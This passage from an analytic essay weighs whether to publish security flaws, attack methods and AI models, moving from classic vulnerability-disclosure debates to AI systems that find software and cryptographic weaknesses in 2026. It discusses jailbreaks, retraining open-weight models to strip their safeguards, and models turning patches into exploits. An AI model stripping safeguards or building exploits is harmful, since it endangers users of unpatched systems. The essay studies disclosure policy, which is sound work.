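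The two cases also differ in whether a defence exists. The photo viewer's programmers can remove the flaw by adding the missing check. No similar fix exists for the fraud involving the chief executive, because it relied on people recognising each other by voice, which is a useful habit rather than a mistake. Software might detect artificial voices, but it would have to listen to private calls and would raise false alarms. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose a voice detector also caught 95% of fakes, wrongly flagged 5% of genuine calls, and monitored 10,000 calls of which 100 were fake. It would catch 95 fakes and flag 495 genuine calls, so about five in six alarms would be false.

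The last factor is *how hard the defence is to spread*. The photo viewer's maker can send an update over the internet. One defence against cloned voices is to ring back before transferring money, but every company and family has to adopt that rule separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss Blaze's method for making master keys, which Schneier had used in 2003 to argue for publication, but they draw the opposite lesson. Blaze wrote that there was no fully effective remedy short of replacing the locks, which would have to be done by hand in every building. Schneier's argument still partly holds, since customers choosing new locks could use the information, but it did much less for people who already had the old ones.

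The framework also predicts that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A paper mainly helps experts who narrowly missed the discovery, while code helps less skilled programmers, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. This weakens Zellers's argument about serious propagandists, because a government with its own AI laboratory may gain little from a published model, but many smaller groups would gain more.

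They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis, which they called preliminary, deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out all benefits other than security, including scientific progress and the chance for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing. Research that does some harm to security may therefore still be worth publishing.

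Their account of software is a little too favourable to disclosure. They assume that attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, but the low rediscovery rate that Ablon and Bogart reported casts doubt on that. Users also install patches more slowly than this account suggests. The contrast with AI therefore depends mostly on software flaws usually having a patch.

### A field with no vendor

In biology, too, a newly discovered danger may have no fix. Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, described moving from software to biosecurity and finding that good habits in one field were bad in the other. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of how they broke a system, partly to teach others to do the same. His new colleagues discouraged people from looking for new biological dangers and kept quiet about those they knew of. They spoke of *information hazards*,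 which are risks of harm from spreading true information.

Kaufman traces the difference to what happens once people know about a weakness. A software company can repair its product, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users can often protect themselves easily. Biology has no vendor to issue a repair, and a specific fix can take years, while a general one may be impossible. He asks readers to imagine a society full of driverless cars and robot surgeons in which computer security never developed as a field and the original programmers left long ago. He says it would go badly if people there adopted the habits of modern security researchers.

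Some biologists are less cautious. Kaufman describes an older set of norms in biology, even more open than those of computer security, that developed when the main threats were natural diseases rather than terrorists who could use published research.

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Marks (2023) tried to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI, though he said he only about half endorsed the result. In a footnote, he suggested that releasing AI models may resemble biology more than software, and mentioned the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who told nobody about his idea for a gene drive (a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population) until he was sure it favoured defence.

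Under his plan, someone would test a model before release for serious new harms it could cause, and report them to people able to respond. The developer would then help prepare for those harms. If the model could expertly write fraudulent emails to many targets at once, the public would first need a reliable tool for detecting them. If it could guide an amateur through making a new pathogen, the authorities might have to shut down DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders. The developer could publish the model only after these preparations. Marks left open whether the company, the government or a third party should do the testing.

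His plan has no deadline, so a model stays unpublished for as long as preparation takes. Culp's 2001 rule had the same weakness. Marks saw the problem and suggested fining companies that delayed. A commenter on his post expected the plan to amount to a ban on open models, because no tester could rule out every new harm. A fixed deadline would push people to prepare faster, but it could also force the release of a model that helps make a pathogen before anyone can stop the pathogen. Schneier made his exception for air traffic control for much the same reason.

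*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that comparing AI to biology is misleading too. Pathogens attack bodies, which doctors understand increasingly well, whereas AI could do damage through computers, courts, politics and much else. This is a fair objection to treating all AI research like work on viruses, but it doesn't support applying software disclosure rules everywhere, because only some of those targets can be patched.

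### The case for outside scrutiny

An older argument for openness in computer security concerns a system's design more than its individual flaws. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the system. They accept that hiding a good design makes an attack harder. But its owners may start to rely on secrecy and become falsely confident, while outsiders who might have found mistakes never see the design. The American standards agency NIST therefore chooses encryption methods through competitions in which anyone can examine the candidates.

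Their main example is anonymized data. Companies and public bodies used to publish census data, viewing histories and school records with the names removed. Researchers then showed they could identify people in such data. Latanya Sweeney identified people in American medical data using dates of birth, gender and zip codes. Experts had already expressed doubts, but only published attacks made organizations more careful. The attacks also encouraged work on better methods, although nobody could withdraw the data already released.

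This is good evidence for publishing attacks on a defence that people wrongly trust. It is less relevant to GPT-2 or voice cloning. Kerckhoffs wanted to protect the users of a system from their enemies, but a perfectly designed voice cloner still lets its users deceive other people. Hall and colleagues compare this kind of misuse to the misuse of encrypted messaging and Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Security researchers have defended these tools even though criminals use them, because they also protect dissidents and journalists. Hall and colleagues call the parallel with AI limited and say the right answer depends on the context.

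Hall and colleagues concede other differences. Security researchers can usually examine a program separately from the private data it handles, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which the developer may have no right to publish. Revealing how developers train or filter a model can also help people game those measures, so openness may make the system work less well. They know of no good equivalent of this problem in security research. Security also has no equivalent of the fear that spreading a technology could threaten human survival.

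### Reporting flaws in AI systems

The security model fits better when the thing to publish is a flaw in an AI product, such as a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. The chatbot has a vendor, and if it runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with Passport in 2001. Researchers also face obstacles familiar from computer security. Hall and colleagues point out that many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the necessary testing, and that some researchers have had to redact their findings.

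In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for such flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would submit reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who tested in good faith. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's, so a researcher who published as soon as the first company had fixed it could expose the rest.

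Some AI flaws make it hard to decide whom to tell. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that reveals text memorized from its training data. The researcher could tell the developer, the owner of the text or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict. Repairs are also harder to judge. A company may block one prompt while a reworded version still works, much as some vendors blocked only the attack in Project Zero's report.

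### Open weights

A developer that releases a model as *open weights* lets anyone download it and run it on their own machines. The developer can publish an improved version later but can't recall the first. People endangered by a software flaw can protect themselves by installing a patch, but a patch to an open-weights model would have to be installed on the attacker's machine, and the attacker can keep the old copy.

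Safeguards inside a model offer limited protection once its weights are public. As Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes, a developer may train its model not to hack, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to hack. In *Public Weights?*, Kaufman regrets the prospect of a few cautious organisations controlling all access to language models, but he sees no way to avoid both that outcome and widespread destruction unless developers find safeguards that users can't easily remove.

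Neither released model weights nor a published exploit can be recalled, but an exploit stops working on each machine that gets the patch. That is why the danger in Schneier's graph eventually falls. The danger from released weights falls only as potential targets become harder to attack, which could take years when the threat is a cloned voice or a pathogen.

Many models are still worth releasing. Marks thought that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, made no significant new harm possible and had helped research on AI safety. Open weights also allow the fullest outside scrutiny, because researchers can take the model apart and retrain it. Grover's makers, for example, had to retrain the model to turn it into a detector. Zellers doubted that restricted access could serve the same purpose, since a service open enough for serious research would probably be open enough for misuse.

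The fact that a released model can't be recalled is also the best argument for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI learned something from each stage and could still withhold the next model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with about 350 million weights scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But a survey of readers can't show what propagandists will do with a model, and OpenAI could find that out only after releasing it.

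## What should be published when AI finds the flaws?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of what people might write with it. In April 2026 another AI company, Anthropic, held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Until then, people had mostly argued separately about whether to publish flaws and whether to publish AI models, but Anthropic had to decide both at once.

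### A flaw, a method and a model

Suppose an AI model finds the missing check in the photo viewer. The model's developer can withhold the flaw, the *method* that found it (the instructions and supporting software used with the model), or the *model*, which can find more flaws. Culp and Schneier argued in 2001 mainly about flaws and the code that exploits them. People found the flaws then, so the question of withholding a model didn't arise.

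A flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the patch, so that is a reasonable time to publish it. There is no similar time for publishing the method used to find it, because the method still works on other programs after the photo viewer's maker has fixed the flaw. Releasing the model is riskier still, because people who couldn't find flaws on their own could use it to search for them.

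### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, through its Project Glasswing program. Many of them make widely used software and could look for flaws in it before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. One, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two.

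In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published that month, Schneier called the decision to let vendors patch first sensible and in many respects what security researchers had long urged. But Anthropic had described its successes without publishing the figures needed to judge them. For example, security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. If it raises thousands of false alarms, an attacker still needs experts to sort through them, and the model is less dangerous than it sounds.

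Schneier also doubted that 50 companies had enough expertise. Such models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux, and probably worse on medical devices or industrial controls. An attacker who knows that equipment well could make up for the model's weakness, but Anthropic's engineers might not. He therefore asked for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. He did not ask Anthropic to make the model widely available.

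In 2001 he opposed handing out easy-to-use attack tools, and a model that builds exploits on request is close to being one. But the model also finds flaws that defenders need to repair, so withholding it would hurt them too.

Withholding a model works only until others catch up. Schneier noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models, although a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced it. On 9 June Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The Glasswing members had a head start of about two months.

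### Is ninety days now too long?

If AI lets many people find flaws quickly, waiting 90 days for a patch becomes more dangerous. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued in May 2026 that the 90-day window no longer made sense. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions he thought AI had undermined: that the person reporting a flaw is probably the only one who has found it, that any other finder will be slow, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

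Anand had reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that ten people had reported it before him, all within six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet, if ten honest researchers had found it. One shop can't show how often this happens. Herr and colleagues found that the rate of rediscovery within 90 days was highest for Android, at about 20%, but their records predate these AI tools. If AI made rediscovery ten times faster, and the chance of it stayed the same from day to day, about 90% of such flaws would have a second finder within 90 days, and about 20% would have one within nine days. Repeating Herr's count on reports from 2026 would show whether anything like this has happened.

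Anand's next example was React, a popular toolkit for building websites. After its developers released several security patches, he used a language model to build a working exploit from the changes in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experts days. His exploit only made a server stop responding, and more complicated attacks may take longer. Because he worked from patches that were already out, the example is a good reason for users to install patches at once, but weak evidence about how long vendors should have to write them.

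The Linux flaw Dirty Frag is a harder case for defenders of the deadline. In late April, a team published another Linux flaw, Copy Fail, which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail within days. About a week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and the groups that distribute Linux agreed to keep Dirty Frag secret for five days while the groups prepared patches. Other people published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

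So even five days can be too long. But this flaw was unusually hard to keep secret. Copy Fail had just drawn attention to similar weaknesses, many groups had to prepare patches, and Kim had already submitted his own patches in public, which may have revealed the flaw. A company that can fix its own closed product without telling anyone else has a better chance of keeping a flaw secret.

Vendors also still need time to fix flaws. As of 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 57 flaws that it had reported that year and vendors had fixed. Vendors fixed 54 of them within 90 days, but the median fix took 42 days, and only five took a week or less. A one-week deadline would have made the other 52 public without a patch, unless vendors had worked much faster. When Project Zero rewrote its policy on 13 November because of AI, it kept its 90-day deadline.

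Anand is probably right that 90 days is too long for flaws that many people can find with the same tools. But a much shorter deadline for every flaw would expose users when only the researcher has found the flaw, and nobody yet knows how common that is.

A shorter deadline also doesn't give vendors more programmers to fix flaws. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, contains the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser. She argues that AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them, and that decades of hasty software development have left many to find. She wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate patching nationally and internationally, and she calls for sustained investment in automatic repair.

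A coordinating body would help with systems that no single vendor can fix, including old equipment that nobody supports any more. But it would hold many unpatched flaws, which would make it a target for spies. It would also need its own deadlines, which CERT lacked in the early 1990s.

### HAWK and AES, July 2026

Mythos Preview had also found flaws in cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. A patch can fix those mistakes. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms themselves.

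One flaw was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a website or message is genuine. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they become powerful enough. NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours. It reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, and short keys had been much of HAWK's appeal.

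The other result concerned AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Researchers often study weakened versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, though the attack was still far too demanding to carry out. The attack does not break the full cipher, which has ten rounds in the version Anthropic studied.

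Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. In July it published both papers, demonstration code for the HAWK attack, the prompts its researcher had used for AES, and a record of the model's reasoning when it found the key idea. The model itself stayed restricted. Publishing was easy to defend because no product depended on HAWK or on seven-round AES. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

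Keeping a method secret may protect very little, judging by the prompts, which contained no cryptographic insight. The researcher mainly told the model to stop assuming the task was impossible and to look for something new. The researcher had also built software for running experiments, but the model rewrote part of it. Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Anthropic's prompts are probably unnecessary for anyone with an equally capable model and would be of little use without one.

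Publishing the AES result also let other experts check it. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that endangered systems in use, and said academia, government and industry would all have to help answer that question.

### The lattice findings, November 2026

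In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers new findings about *lattice* problems, the mathematics behind some of the main encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours spread before the findings were published. On 26 November *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A website then appeared for a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing respected cryptographers and promising a statement. People took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

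Charles Hoskinson, a cryptographer who knew of the findings, posted a *hash* of the paper's title, a kind of fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* how Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until the hash of one matched.

Anthropic published the findings on 30 November, including a new quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves certain structured lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible. Aaronson concluded that cryptographers could no longer assume these problems were hard for a quantum computer, but he expected the algorithm to be impractical even on a large one. The review group found that using it against the current post-quantum standards would take more computation than known attacks, so the paper put no system in immediate danger.

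Knodel wished that commentators had waited for the paper, and wrote that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate". She pointed out that a correct proof does not by itself establish what a result means for security, so experts need time to work that out. Her argument supports waiting days or weeks, but gives much less support to keeping a result secret for years. The November rumours suggest that such secrecy would be hard to maintain once many people know that a result exists.

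### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in current use. The quoted warning did not name the affected algorithms, but the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advice that some common methods based on elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Urgent advice to replace an algorithm can reveal something about an undisclosed flaw, much as a patch does.

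Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement three days later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

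Four months after publishing its HAWK attack in full, Anthropic was withholding flaws and methods and restricting what its models would do. Its statement gave no date for publishing the details. A fixed deadline would be hard to defend, because replacing a cipher takes far longer than patching a program.

A photo viewer can still open old pictures after it is patched, but a new cipher works only if both ends of a connection support it. A browser can't rely on one until the websites it visits support it too, and switching off the old cipher early would cut off people with older equipment. Cryptographers also need years to design and test a replacement. NIST's post-quantum effort has lasted nearly a decade. It produced its first standards in 2024, and government deadlines for the change run to 2035, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*. Anthropic and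 OpenAI had expected their own move to take several more years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

A new cipher also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Publishing the details after 90 days would leave most users exposed until they switched ciphers, and their old messages would remain exposed after that.

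### The request to pause research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government went further than asking for secrecy and asked AI companies to pause some of their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

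VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that all three had paused at the NSA's request. Its unnamed sources said that Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic had paused in October. The joint statement of 5 December did not announce a pause. If the October date is right, the pause did not prevent Anthropic from publishing its lattice findings.

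The same sources said the NSA was considering further controls. It might require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and demand to see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. The NSA also breaks codes, so it might have a reason to delay the repair if it saw a weakness early.

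Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed only in part. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly while people work out what it means and prepare a response. But Goldwasser opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

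Her distinction between research and disclosure works only if the laboratories can keep their findings secret. If a foreign government can steal unpublished results, research creates a danger even when nobody publishes it. A pause works only if rivals can't make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses independently, which suggests that other capable laboratories could find some too.

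On those figures, a pause would delay rivals by months at most, while replacing the vulnerable ciphers could take years. A pause would also slow testing of the replacements, which matters because the November findings concerned the same branch of mathematics as the main new standards. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for tighter security at the laboratories than for stopping the research. The joint statement cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, although both companies had reportedly paused.

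Reuters compared the possible controls to the US government's failed attempt in the 1990s to restrict the use and export of strong encryption. That dispute was about who could have encryption, rather than about publishing its flaws. Goldwasser appealed to cryptography's tradition of open testing, and Knodel to established procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities. Raphael Khoury, a reader of Schneier's blog, made a more direct link to the older disclosure debate by suggesting, in a comment on Hathaway's article, that people revisit Swire's model in light of AI.

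The model gives reasons both for and against publishing a weakness in a widely used cipher. Attackers can study a public cipher at home as often as they like, so they may find the weakness without help. But the cipher's users can't act quickly on published details, so for months or years those details would mostly help attackers.
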